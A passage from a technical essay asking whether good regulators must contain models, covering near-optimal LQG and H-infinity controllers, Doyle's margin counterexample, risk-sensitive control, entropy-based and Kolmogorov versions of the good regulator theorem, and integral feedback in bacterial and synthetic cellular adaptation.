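The conclusion weakens further when the controller only has to be nearly optimal. Doyle, Glover and colleagues describe every controller that keeps the H2 norm below a given bound. Each is the optimal controller connected to a stable block, and any stable block works if its squared H2 norm is less than the squared bound minus the squared optimum. In the car example, if the designer wrongly leaves out the drag but keeps the same weights and noise levels, the resulting controller is −399/(s + 39.95), which contains a copy of the wrong plant. Its average cost on the real car is 0.0910, compared with the optimal 0.0907. A tolerance of 0.4% therefore admits a controller with a qualitatively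 wrong model of the car.

### When averaging produces an integrator

The car's controller had no integrator under either norm, because white noise has no persistent part to cancel. But the plant in the LQG equations includes any model of how the disturbances arise. If that model contains a persistent disturbance, the filter has to copy that part of the model too.

Suppose the slope δ changes slowly, following dδ/dt = −0.025δ plus white noise, so that a hill fades over about 40 time units. The Kalman filter now estimates both the car's deviation and the slope. If the cost counts x² and the force left over after cancelling the hill, the optimal controller is v = −19x̂ − δ̂, where the slope estimate follows

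dδ̂/dt = −0.025δ̂ + L₂(y − x̂).

This is a leaky integrator driven by the filter's prediction errors, and its leak matches the rate at which hills fade. As that rate, here 0.025, shrinks to zero, the slope becomes a random walk and the integrator becomes exact.

In that limit, an average-case condition can force an integrator however much error it tolerates. The variance of a random walk grows without limit, so if a loop passes even 0.1% of a constant slope to the error, its mean-square error eventually exceeds any bound. A finite average error therefore requires the gain from slope to error to be exactly zero at zero frequency, and Sontag's division then gives an integrator in the loop. The bound (ε/λ)|w₀|² from the linear theory likewise falls to zero when the variance λ of a mode becomes infinite. Real hills don't steepen without limit, though, so a realistic noise model would bring back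 the leak.

The standard LQG equations break down when a plant has random noise and also a constant disturbance, or a sinusoid of known frequency but unknown amplitude and phase. Sparks and Bernstein (1997), in *Optimal Rejection of Stochastic and Deterministic Disturbances*, explain that the internal model's modes neither grow nor decay and do not show up in the H2 cost, so the Riccati equation has no stabilizing solution. They add the internal model by hand, with one copy for each measured output, because a single copy would only bring one combination of the outputs to zero.

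The rest of the controller minimizes the sum of the squared H2 norm for the random noise and an upper bound on the accumulated squared average output while the effect of the persistent disturbance dies out. The bound holds for all disturbance amplitudes up to a given size. Optimization on average therefore sets the remaining gains, while the integrator comes from the requirement that the expected output go to zero for every constant disturbance.

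Minimizing an average-case cost can still yield a regulator that is best for every disturbance in a class. *Universal Regulators for Optimal Tracking in Discrete-Time Systems Affected by Harmonic Disturbances* (Lindquist and Yakubovich, 1999) considers disturbances that are sums of sinusoids with known frequencies and unknown amplitudes and phases. The cost is the long-run time average of a quadratic function of the state, control and tracking error. A "universal" regulator minimizes this cost for every choice of amplitudes and phases without depending on them. Under technical conditions, such a regulator exists if the disturbance has no more components than the regulator has measurements. It is linear, and no nonlinear regulator achieves a lower cost.

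Their proof also shows why averaging over amplitudes changes little here. A linear regulator's cost exceeds the minimum by a sum of squares of quantities that are linear in the amplitudes. If this excess is zero on average over amplitudes that vary in every direction, it is zero for all amplitudes, by the same argument used for zero mean-square error.

With too few measurements, a universal regulator almost never exists. For example, a single sensor might read the sum of two sinusoidal forces of the same frequency, only one of which pushes on the machine. The best response to the reading depends on how large each force usually is, so each distribution of amplitudes has a best regulator, but no regulator is best for all amplitudes.

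When there are enough measurements and controls for exact tracking, regulators with an internal model are only a subclass of the universal ones. Lindquist and Yakubovich recommend this subclass for its robustness, which their definition of "universal" doesn't require. They also derive a condition for the case where the best cost isn't zero, and suggest reading it as a generalized internal model principle.

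### An optimal regulator with no safety margin

The LQG criterion averages over noise but takes the plant as given. With exact state measurements, linear-quadratic regulators with one input were known to stay stable if the phase shifted by up to 60 degrees, or if the actuator's strength halved or rose by any amount. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such margins are guaranteed when a Kalman filter supplies the state, so a slight difference in the plant can make the regulator unstable.

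His example has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + n.

The noise w has intensity σ, the sensor noise n has intensity 1, and the cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal feedback is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂) with f = 2 + √(4 + q), and both filter gains equal g = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the real actuator delivers m times the commanded control while the filter still assumes m = 1, the constant coefficient of the loop's characteristic polynomial is 1 + (1 − m)fg. Stability requires every coefficient to be positive, so the loop is unstable whenever m is more than 1 + 1/(fg).

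With q = σ = 1, fg is about 17.9, so an actuator 6% stronger than expected destabilizes the system. With q = σ = 1000, one 0.1% stronger is enough. Another coefficient limits how much weaker the actuator can be, and that margin also shrinks towards zero as q and σ grow. Doyle pointed out that engineers had often thought a small control penalty and a large assumed noise made a design less sensitive, but here they make it more fragile.

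Some other controllers for the same plant are much less fragile. The note *doyle counterexample* lists computed margins for several. At q = σ = 1, Doyle's LQG controller tolerates actuator strengths from 0.92 to 1.06 and a phase shift of 9 degrees. A conventional PID controller, which combines the error, its integral and its rate of change, tolerates any strength above 0.33 and a phase shift of 46 degrees. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter. In the note, an LQG variant with a very large assumed noise regains nearly all the margins of exact state feedback.

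Applying the H∞ norm to the right signals can expose the problem. The gain from a disturbance added at the actuator to the control signal that responds to it is fg at zero frequency, or 17.9 when q = σ = 1. A controller that kept this gain below 5 at all frequencies would keep the system stable for any actuator strength between 0.8 and 1.2. An H∞ bound on other signals wouldn't necessarily guarantee this.

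Averaging over uncertainty in the plant would also help. If there were a 1% chance that m = 1.06, Doyle's controller would have infinite expected loss, because the loop would be unstable in that case and its error would grow without bound. Minimizing the average would therefore rule that controller out, since a rare case can be ignored only when its loss is bounded.

The trade-off is subtler for plants that perform badly without becoming unstable. Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust H2/H-infinity control under stochastic requirements*, observe that designing for the worst plant often yields a conservative controller, because very rare combinations of parameters determine the design. They instead minimize conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. On a mechanical system, this greatly improved overall performance,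 with some degradation in very rare worst cases.

### A continuous path between the criteria

Risk-sensitive control replaces the average cost E[C] with

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)],

where C is the total cost of a run. A positive θ gives extra weight to expensive runs. As *Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Covariance Steering* (2026) notes, the expression tends to the ordinary average when θ tends to zero. As θ tends to infinity it tends to the largest cost that has any chance of occurring, according to *Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control* (2025). A negative θ gives a risk-seeking criterion, which tolerates bad runs in return for a lower typical cost.

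For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the path between the criteria runs through the H∞ controllers. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, considered all controllers satisfying an H∞ bound γ and showed that the one maximizing a certain entropy integral is the risk-sensitive optimum in the long run. It is also the central controller described above. (Authors who define the integral with the opposite sign call this minimum-entropy control.) With that sign, the quantity to minimize for a single disturbance and output is

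−(γ²/2π) ∫ ln(1 − |G(iω)|²/γ²) dω, where θ = 1/(2γ²).

For large γ this is almost the squared H2 norm, and it grows rapidly where |G| comes close to γ. The peak of height 10 adds 0.32 to the squared H2 norm. It adds 0.37 to this quantity when γ is 20, 1.28 when γ is 10.1, and an infinite amount when γ is 10.

The path can therefore end at a finite θ. In the car example, the bounds 0.10, 0.06 and 0.05 correspond to θ = 50, 139 and 200, and beyond 200 the criterion is infinite for every controller. Increasing θ adds no new kind of component to the controller. For any plant, the central controller has as many state variables as the plant at every γ above the lowest achievable value, so an integrator still has to come from the disturbance model.

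One can also read the risk-sensitive criterion as a worst case over probability distributions. A formula by Donsker and Varadhan, which *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) uses to connect the two, says that it equals the largest value over all distributions Q of

E_Q[C] − KL(Q‖P)/θ.

Here P is the assumed distribution, and the relative entropy KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from it. An opponent may choose Q to make bad runs more likely but incurs a penalty for departing from P, and a larger θ reduces that penalty. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) develops this into a two-player game for a class of nonlinear systems.

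The exponential changes what a small total implies about a rare case. Suppose losses are non-negative and the risk-sensitive criterion, applied to the loss, is at most ε. A case of probability p then contributes at least p·exp(θℓ) to the expectation, and the remaining cases contribute at least 1 − p. It follows that

ℓ ≤ (1/θ) ln(1 + (exp(θε) − 1)/p).

As θ tends to zero, this bound becomes the pointwise bound ε/p. For ε = 0.001 and p = 0.0001, the pointwise bound is 10, while this bound is 0.46 at θ = 10, 0.07 at θ = 100 and 0.01 at θ = 1,000. The criterion is never smaller than the ordinary average and rises with θ whenever the loss varies, so holding it at 0.001 also becomes harder as θ grows.

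## Is the good regulator theorem already an average-case result?

The H2 and H∞ norms measure how large an error is, whereas Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem uses entropy to measure how predictable the outcome is. The theorem's success condition is an average over a fixed probability distribution, with zero tolerance, although the paper's title makes a claim about every good regulator. The conclusion applies to rare states only because the tolerance is zero.

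### The proof

The set-up has three variables. S is the state of the regulated system, such as the weather around a house, and it takes each value s with a known probability p(s). R is the regulator's action. Z is the outcome, which depends on the other two through a fixed function, Z = ψ(R, S). A regulator amounts to a table of probabilities p(r|s), which give the frequency of each action in each state. This table and p(s) together determine how often each outcome occurs, and hence the entropy in bits:

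H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z)).

The entropy H(Z) is zero if the same outcome always occurs and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. Conant and Ashby chose it over root-mean-square error because it also applies to outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator gives a lower H(Z).

The proof uses the fact that making two outcomes' probabilities more unequal lowers the entropy. If outcomes z₁ and z₂ have probabilities a and b, with a ≥ b, then moving an amount δ of probability from z₂ to z₁ changes the entropy at the rate log₂((b − δ)/(a + δ)) per unit of δ, which is negative.

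Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes causes z₁ and sometimes z₂. A regulator that, in that state, always caused whichever of the two is more common overall would have lower outcome entropy, which contradicts optimality. So an optimal regulator produces only one outcome in each state, although different states may have different outcomes.

When several actions lead to the same outcome, an optimal regulator can choose among them at random, which Conant and Ashby call unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulators take one action in each state, so the action is a function of the state. Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

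*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) illustrates the proof with three equally likely states and the following outcomes.

| Action | Outcome in s₁ | Outcome in s₂ | Outcome in s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
| r₂ | z₃ | z₁ | z₂ |
| r₃ | z₂ | z₁ | z₁ |

Suppose a regulator tosses a coin between r₁ and r₂ in state s₁, and takes r₂ in s₂ and r₃ in s₃. It produces z₁ five times in six and z₃ otherwise, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. If it instead always takes r₁ in s₁, it always produces z₁ and the entropy is zero. It could also toss a coin between r₂ and r₃ in s₂ without raising the entropy, because both lead to z₁, but it would no longer be one of the simplest regulators.

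### Where the distribution enters

The proof improves a regulator by changing what it does in one state, which changes the entropy only if that state has positive probability. Exactly minimizing the entropy therefore constrains the regulator in every state with positive probability and in no others, as zero average loss does.

The probabilities can also determine which action is best. Suppose s₁ always leads to outcome a and s₂ always leads to outcome b, but in s₃ the regulator can cause either. If the states have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, causing a in s₃ gives an entropy of 0.88 bits and causing b gives 1 bit. If s₁ and s₂ swap probabilities, b becomes the better choice. *A straightforward explanation* claims that changing the distribution over S doesn't change the optimal regulator, but this is guaranteed only when some regulator can reach zero entropy and every state keeps a positive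 probability. Conant and Ashby note that the function from states to actions changes as p(S) changes. If p(S) drifts slowly, their theorem holds over any period in which the probabilities are roughly constant.

This example also shows how entropy differs from an ordinary average loss. We can write H(Z) as an average over states by giving each state a loss of log₂(1/p(z)), where z is the outcome in that state. But this loss depends on how common the outcome is across all states, so the best action in one state can depend on the outcomes in other states.

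### A tolerance measured in bits

Suppose that s₃ in the table has a probability of only 0.001, and that the regulator takes r₂ there, as it does in s₂. The outcome is then z₂ once in a thousand times and z₁ otherwise. The entropy is

0.001 × log₂(1000) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.0100 + 0.0014 = 0.0114 bits.

With a tolerance of 0.02 bits, this regulator qualifies even though it ignores the difference between s₂ and s₃. It would still qualify if it acted at random in s₃, and its action would then no longer be a function of the state.

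If all the failures lead to the same second outcome, a tolerance of 0.02 bits limits the total probability of that outcome to about 0.0019. The regulator can then fail at most 0.38% of the time in a state of probability 0.5, but it can fail every time in a state of probability 0.0019 or less. This is the same pointwise bound as before, with 0.0019 in place of ε.

Entropy gives rare failures more weight than an error rate does. A failure with probability 0.001 contributes 0.001 to an error rate and 0.0114 bits to the entropy. For a failure with probability one in a million, the entropy in bits is about 21 times the error rate. But a failure's contribution to the entropy still shrinks to zero as the failure becomes rarer, so any positive tolerance allows the regulator to fail in some sufficiently rare state. The entropy is slightly higher when failures lead to different wrong outcomes. Ten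 states of probability 0.0001 give 0.0147 bits if each leads to a different wrong outcome, compared with 0.0114 if they all lead to the same one.

Entropy also does not depend on which outcome is the usual one. In the table, a regulator that takes r₃ in s₁, r₁ in s₂ and r₂ in s₃ always produces z₂, so its entropy is zero too. If z₁ is a comfortable room and z₂ a freezing one, the two regulators are equally good by this criterion. *A straightforward explanation* gives Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F. A tolerance has the same problem, since a room that is freezing 99.9% of the time and comfortable otherwise has an entropy of 0.0114 bits, the same as a room that is comfortable 99.9% of the time and freezing otherwise.

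The theorem has no conclusion about a regulator that is only close to the minimum. A related theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, from 2004, does cover such cases, and *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains it. Let X be the initial state of the environment, A the action and Y the final state, and let ΔH be the reduction in entropy from X to Y. Then

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A).

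ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any policy without information about X could achieve on any initial distribution. I(X; A) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the initial state.

In the post's main example, a computer draws one of the 32 five-bit strings at random and a player then enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it drew. The initial entropy is 5 bits. The best player who sees none of the drawn bits lowers it to 4.94 bits, a player who sees the first two lowers it to 4.63, and a player who sees all five lowers it to zero.

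The bound gives the minimum information a successful player must have about the computer's string. For this game ΔH_blind is 1 bit, which a blind player achieves if the computer draws only 00000 and one other string, with equal probability. In the original game, a player who reaches zero entropy must therefore have at least 4 bits of information, and one who gets within 0.02 bits of zero must have at least 3.98, so the tolerance lowers the requirement by only the same amount. But mutual information is also an average over states. Knowing whether a state of probability 0.001 has occurred provides at most 0.0114 bits, so the bound can hold even if the player's action never depends on this.

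### Is a function of the state a model?

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) suggests that Conant and Ashby's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls the main theorem correct but trivial. Most of the criticism concerns the word "model".

Even a constant function of the state qualifies as a model in the theorem's sense. Suppose we add an action r₄ to the table that leads to z₁ in every state. A regulator that always takes r₄ is optimal and as simple as possible, but its action carries no information about the state. Earplugs, an example from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, similarly reduce noise without responding to the particular sound, while noise-cancelling headphones have to detect the sound to produce its inverse.

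At the other extreme, the regulator can copy the state. Wentworth points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of S, so a regulator that simply outputs S would count as a model of it, however complicated S is. Conant and Ashby's diagram instead shows a regulator that receives information about the causes of disturbances. They considered this better than reacting to errors, and gave the example of a cow whose skin senses cold air before its blood temperature falls. They argued that a regulator that only reacts to errors can never bring the entropy to zero, because some error must occur first. (The internal model principle doesn't contradict this, as it only requires the error to vanish in the long run.)

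The proof still works if the regulator sees an input X from which it could work out S. Its action is then a function of S, but it needn't compute S to choose that action. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the result to inputs that reveal S only partly and to outcomes that are partly random. If the regulator randomises between two actions for a given input, it mixes their outcome distributions. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, so one of the two actions alone is at least as good as the mixture. The regulator also doesn't need to act differently on two inputs that imply the same probabilities for S. The simplest optimal regulator's action therefore depends on its input only through the posterior distribution P(S|X), the probabilities of the system's states given that input. The post stresses that this result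 is about behaviour and doesn't determine the regulator's internal structure.

The word "every" in the title is also too strong, because the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Selecting regulators only for low entropy doesn't remove unnecessary complexity, since a random choice between equivalent actions doesn't affect the result. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) finds no immediate use for the theorem in the study of neural networks, partly because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. Conant and Ashby drew a much stronger conclusion, that the brain must model its environment.

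### When the task comes later

Wentworth's repair begins by replacing entropy with expected utility. For an observation x, the regulator takes the action r that maximizes

Σ P(s|x) u(r, s), summed over the states s,

where u(r, s) is the average utility of taking r in state s. Unlike entropy, this quantity can be maximized separately for each observation. Again, the simplest optimal regulator acts as a function of the posterior.

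The success condition is now explicitly average-case, and even an exactly optimal regulator can fail in some states. Suppose that after observation x the system is in state s₁ with probability 0.999 and s₂ with probability 0.001. The action that suits s₁ is optimal unless it loses more than 999 times as much in s₂ as it gains in s₁. A regulator with zero regret therefore takes the best action on average for each observation that can occur, but it may still do badly in a rare state that it can't distinguish from a common one.

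This version still concerns behaviour only. Wentworth's revised theorem reaches a conclusion about what the regulator stores by having information arrive in two steps. The regulator sees X and keeps a summary M of it. It then sees Y, which determines the task, and chooses its action based only on M and Y. The theorem assumes that the regulator maximizes expected utility, that M contains as little information as possible, and that the possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two observations with different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one task.

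The proof compares pairs of observations:

1. If two observations give the same posterior, the best response to every task is the same for both. Telling them apart would add information to M without raising utility, so the smallest optimal M doesn't do so.
2. If two observations give different posteriors, some task requires a different response after each. M must therefore differ, because the regulator no longer has X when the task arrives.

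M is thus in one-to-one correspondence with the posterior distribution over S. The theorem leaves the encoding open, but it determines what information the regulator must keep, which Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't. (Wentworth assumes a unique optimal strategy to keep the proof short, and says that the conclusion survives without this assumption.)

Exact optimality requires a regulator to distinguish two observations if any task with positive probability depends on the difference, however rare that task is. This no longer holds if the regulator is allowed a small average error. Suppose the system is a pair of fair coins, and the regulator sees both. With probability 0.999 it must later name the face of the first coin, and with probability 0.001 that of the second. An optimal regulator has to store both faces, which takes 2 bits. A regulator that stores only the first and guesses the second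 makes an error 0.05% of the time, so it meets a tolerance of 0.05% average error with a summary half the size.

In the exact theorem, requiring M to be as small as possible removes only information that is useless for every task. With a tolerance, it also removes information that is useful for rare tasks, so M no longer contains the full posterior.

### Success without probabilities

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers all good regulators, without a simplicity condition or a probability distribution. They consider an agent and an environment that affect each other deterministically in discrete time steps. An observer specifies a good set G of combined states, such as those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set of combined states, called a regulating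 set R, that the system never leaves once inside.

This condition requires that, from any state in R, every later state is good. But since the system is deterministic, a single starting state from which every later state is good is enough to supply a regulating set.

The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about the environment that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. When the agent is in state x, its "belief" is the set of environment states that can accompany x in R. After an action and a sensor reading, the new belief must include every environment state that the old belief and the reading allow. It may include others, since the agent may forget.

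For example, suppose a room warms by 1°C per step when its heater is on and cools by 1°C per step when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater on at 20°C or below and off at 24°C or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. One regulating set consists of temperatures from 20°C to 23°C with the heater on and from 21°C to 24°C with it off. An observer can say that a thermostat whose heater is on "believes" the temperature to be between 20°C and 23°C. One step later the temperature must be between 21°C and 24°C. If the reading is below 24°C, the heater stays on, and the new belief, 20°C to 23°C, includes every temperature still possible.

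Virgo and colleagues accept that the model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, to which the theorem applies. Because a doorstop has only one state, the belief assigned to it never changes, unlike the beliefs of a detective who gradually eliminates suspects. They don't think it is necessarily a good idea to take this interpretation seriously. The theorem shows only that an observer can adopt such an interpretation, and another observer might adopt a different one. It holds for every good regulator because it requires much less internal structure than the internal model principle does.

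The definition of success has no tolerance, so a rare disturbance either counts fully or not at all. Suppose the room temperature drops out of the good range whenever someone opens the window. If the window eventually opens from every starting state, the thermostat isn't a good regulator, even if this happens only once in a million steps. If the window never opens from some starting state, the thermostat is a good regulator, and the regulating set R excludes the openings. The observer then attributes to the thermostat a belief that they can't happen. R acts like the support of a probability distribution, since cases outside it don't affect the result.

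### Success on a single record

Ruffini's compression criterion also avoids a distribution over disturbances, but it defines success on a single run. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a record x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The world W and the regulator R are treated as programs, and regulation succeeds if Δ, the complexity of the unregulated record minus that of the regulated one, is positive. "Model" here means the mutual algorithmic information M(W:R), the number of bits by which knowing R shortens the shortest description of W.

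Probability does enter, but over programs. Ruffini assumes that each additional bit in a program's length halves its prior probability. Given the regulated record x and the complexity of the unregulated one, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator satisfies

P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ), where C is a constant.

A world that produces a complicated record on its own must itself have a long description. If the regulator shares little information with it, the pair also has a long description and is therefore an improbable explanation of a simple record. If Δ is 100 bits and M is 60, for example, the factor is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Ruffini concludes that M is unlikely to fall far short of Δ, but this needs a further argument about how the probabilities of the many pairs with small M add up, because a bound on each pair doesn't by itself bound their total.

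A disturbance that doesn't occur during the run has no effect on Δ. A failure that occurs is counted by the number of bits needed to describe it. In a run of a million steps, it takes about 20 bits to specify when a single failure happened. A thousand failures at random times take about 11,400 bits, or 0.0114 per step, the same figure as in the entropy example. (Ruffini notes that, for data from a stationary random source, the compressed length per sample converges to the entropy rate.) But if the failures occur at exactly every thousandth step, a short program can generate the pattern, so they add very few bits. A large constant error is also as easy to compress as a small one, so this criterion can also favour a regulator that holds a room at 350°F.

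## Must a cell adapt exactly, or only on average?

Conant and Ashby average over the states of the regulated system, but their regulator can be perfectly reliable. A living cell's regulators are not perfectly reliable, because they consist of molecules that react at random moments, sometimes with only a few copies present. The first theorems about cells left out this randomness, and including it changes both the success condition and the structure that condition implies.

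### Adaptation in a swimming bacterium

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs interrupted by random tumbles. When the concentration of an attractive chemical rises, the receptors that detect it become less active and the cell tumbles less often. The receptors' activity then returns to its earlier level, although the chemical is still there. Biologists call this steering by chemical signals chemotaxis.

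Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model of how the activity returns. The cell attaches methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, to its receptors, and these make the receptors more active. One enzyme adds tags at a steady rate r, while another removes them only from active receptors. If M is the number of attached tags and A is the receptor activity, the model in its simplest form is

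dM/dt = r − bA.

When the attractant lowers A, tag removal slows and M rises until A is back at r/b, which doesn't depend on the attractant's concentration. M therefore accumulates the difference between the activity and its set value, which makes it an integrator. Yi and colleagues showed that integral control is built into this model's structure, and argued that any robust implementation of perfect adaptation needs some form of it.

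The "for every" here ranges over constant levels of attractant and over the rates r and b. Changing r or b moves the set value, but the activity still returns exactly to the new value after each stimulus. The range is limited because a receptor has only a few places for tags. The guarantee also requires a constant input, as Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, and a swimming bacterium keeps changing its own input. If M has to rise at a steady rate v to offset an ever-increasing concentration, the equation gives A = (r − v)/b, so the activity stays below its set value while the increase continues. This is the error that a single integrator leaves on a ramp, and it helps the bacterium by making it tumble less while conditions improve.

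### Which networks can adapt?

In 2009, Ma and colleagues searched for adaptation among networks of three proteins, where each protein can activate, repress or have no effect on itself and each of the others. According to *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches*, this gives 19,683 possible wirings, and they tried 10,000 sets of parameters for each wiring they simulated. Their success condition allowed approximate adaptation. It required a precision above 10, meaning that the output's lasting relative change had to be less than a tenth of the input's. It also required a sensitivity above 1, which excludes networks that barely respond, much as Sontag's signal-detection condition does. Only 395 wirings adapted robustly. All had either negative feedback through a buffering protein or an incoherent feedforward loop, in which the input affects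 the output along two paths with opposite effects.

The cruise control with the sluggish slope sensor was also an incoherent feedforward loop, and it worked only with exact tuning. Chemical reactions can avoid the need for tuning because a reaction's rate can depend on the product of two concentrations. Suppose a signal d produces X at rate ed and Z at rate ad. Z decays at rate cz and removes X at rate fzx. In the steady state, z = ad/c and therefore x = ec/(fa). The signal cancels out for any positive values of the four constants.

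*The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size* (Araujo and Liotta, 2018) proved that every network that adapts robustly to a lasting change in a stimulus breaks down into modules of two classes, which Hirono and colleagues identify with negative feedback and incoherent feedforward. *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (Araujo and Liotta, 2023) covered reaction networks more generally and found that several independent integrals can together make a molecule adapt.

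Cells rarely face one disturbance at a time. A change in temperature, for example, alters many reaction rates at once. Gupta and Khammash (2022), in *Universal structural requirements for maximal robust perfect adaptation in biomolecular networks*, therefore studied the strongest form of perfect adaptation, in which the output's set value depends on as few rate constants as possible. Hirono and colleagues went further and considered any combination of outputs and parameters. They also required adaptation to survive changes in the mathematical form of the reaction rates, because the usual law, in which a rate is proportional to the product of the reactants' concentrations, can fail in a cell's crowded interior.

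A two-step chain illustrates their result. The cell makes X₁ at 10 molecules a minute, converts it to X₂, and then removes X₂. If each molecule is converted or removed at a rate of 1 per minute, the steady state has 10 molecules of each species. If the conversion rate doubles, the number of X₁ molecules falls to 5. The number of X₂ molecules rises for a while and then returns to 10, because in the steady state the cell must remove 10 a minute, however fast it converts X₁. This holds for any form of the conversion rate that allows a steady state.

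Hirono and colleagues call a subnetwork like the one formed by X₁ and its conversion reaction a buffering structure. It includes every reaction that consumes one of its species, and its influence index, an integer calculated from its wiring, is zero. Changing parameters inside a buffering structure has no lasting effect on concentrations and reaction rates outside it. Hirono and colleagues proved that these structures, once each is labelled with a parameter and the quantities that parameter leaves unaffected, account for every case of adaptation that doesn't depend on the form of the reaction rates.

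The chain also contains an integrator, although it has no separate controller. The total x₁ + x₂ changes at a rate equal to production minus the removal of X₂, so it accumulates the output's error. When the conversion rate doubles, the total falls from 20 to 15 because the cell removes five extra molecules. The guarantee covers only changes in the conversion rate, since doubling production doubles X₂ permanently.

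### Averaging over random reactions

All these classifications use deterministic models, in which concentrations vary smoothly. In a real cell, the number of molecules changes by whole numbers at random times, and according to *Noise in Biomolecular Systems*, no feedback can fully suppress this noise. A theorem that required every cell to settle exactly at the set value would therefore apply to no cell. Researchers instead require the mean number of molecules across many cells to settle at that value.

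Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2016), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, proposed a controller that meets it. The controller uses two species, Z₁ and Z₂, to regulate a third, X, through four reactions:

1. The cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate μ.
2. The cell makes Z₂ at a rate θX, which is proportional to the current number of X molecules.
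3. A molecule of Z₁ and a molecule of Z₂ annihilate each other, at a rate ηZ₁Z₂.
4. Z₁ promotes the production of a species that leads to more X, at a rate kZ₁.

Writing E for the mean over random histories, the controller's equations are

dE[Z₁]/dt = μ − ηE[Z₁Z₂],

dE[Z₂]/dt = θE[X] − ηE[Z₁Z₂].

One can't solve them directly, because they contain the mean of a product, whose own equation contains further unknown means. But annihilation always removes one molecule of each species, so it leaves the difference Z₁ − Z₂ unchanged. Subtracting the equations gives

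dE[Z₁ − Z₂]/dt = μ − θE[X].

The mean difference integrates the error in the mean of X. If the whole system settles into a statistical steady state, the mean difference stops changing, so E[X] = μ/θ. With μ = 3 and θ = 1, for example, cells have 3 copies of X on average, whatever the other rates are.

Settling is not guaranteed. The same annihilation reaction without feedback, with a constant production rate of 1 for each species, settles in the deterministic model but not in the random one. The difference between the two counts is then a random walk, and after 100 time units its standard deviation is about 14. Feedback from X prevents this drift. For networks whose reactions each involve at most one reactant molecule, Briat and colleagues prove that the loop settles if the network is stable without the controller, X responds to the species that the controller acts on, and the set value is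 within reach. Some set values are out of reach because this controller can only add molecules. If the network already maintains 5 copies of X without any Z₁ and the set value is 3, Z₂ accumulates indefinitely.

Noise can also help. In an example from *Noise in Biomolecular Systems*, the deterministic version of the loop oscillates forever, while the mean of the random version converges to the set value. The equations for that mean contain a covariance between Z₁ and Z₂ that the deterministic equations lack, and Briat and colleagues attribute the stabilization to it. Their conditions don't involve k or η, so any positive values work.

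### "On average" over some things, "for every" over others

The success condition for this controller combines an average with a "for every", as the following table shows.

| What varies | How the condition treats it |
|---|---|
| Times at which individual reactions occur | Average over many cells, or over a long time in one cell |
| Initial numbers of molecules | Every value |
| Rate constants of the controlled network, including lasting disturbances to them | Every value for which the loop settles |
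| The controller's rates k and η | Every value for which the loop settles |
| The controller's rates μ and θ | Their ratio defines the set value |
| Disturbances that keep changing | No guarantee |

Because the mean is never taken over disturbances, good adaptation to common disturbances can't offset poor adaptation to a rare one, though it could under an ordinary average-case condition.

One can verify that a guarantee holds for every choice of rate constants without trying them all. Briat and Khammash (2016), in *Robust ergodicity and tracking in antithetic integral control*, consider networks whose rates are known only to lie within certain intervals. They describe the network by a matrix whose entries give how each species affects the others' rates of change. Every matrix in the range is stable if and only if the one with the largest entries is. Likewise, X responds to the controller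 throughout the range if and only if it responds for the matrix with the smallest entries. Checking the whole family therefore takes no more computation than checking a single network. If only the signs of the entries are known, the guarantee holds for all magnitudes when no species promotes itself through a cycle of others and a path leads from the controller's target to X. In each case, the set value must also be one that X can reach.

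### Why one species is not enough

In the deterministic setting, a controller with a single species V can be enough. Suppose V copies itself at rate αμ per molecule, and X removes it at rate αx per molecule. Then dv/dt = αv(μ − x), so the logarithm of v integrates the error, and x must equal μ in any steady state with some V left. But with random reactions, the last copy of V can disappear, and it can't be replaced because only V makes V. When one copy remains and X is at its set value, the next change in V is as likely to be a removal as a copy. The long-run mean therefore depends on this permanent loss, even if it is very unlikely at any given moment.

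*Rapid prototyping and design of cybergenetic single-cell controllers* describes a test of this controller on living cells. A computer simulated V, read each cell's output through a microscope and responded with light. In the demonstration that the output tracked the set value, V was constrained to stay above zero.

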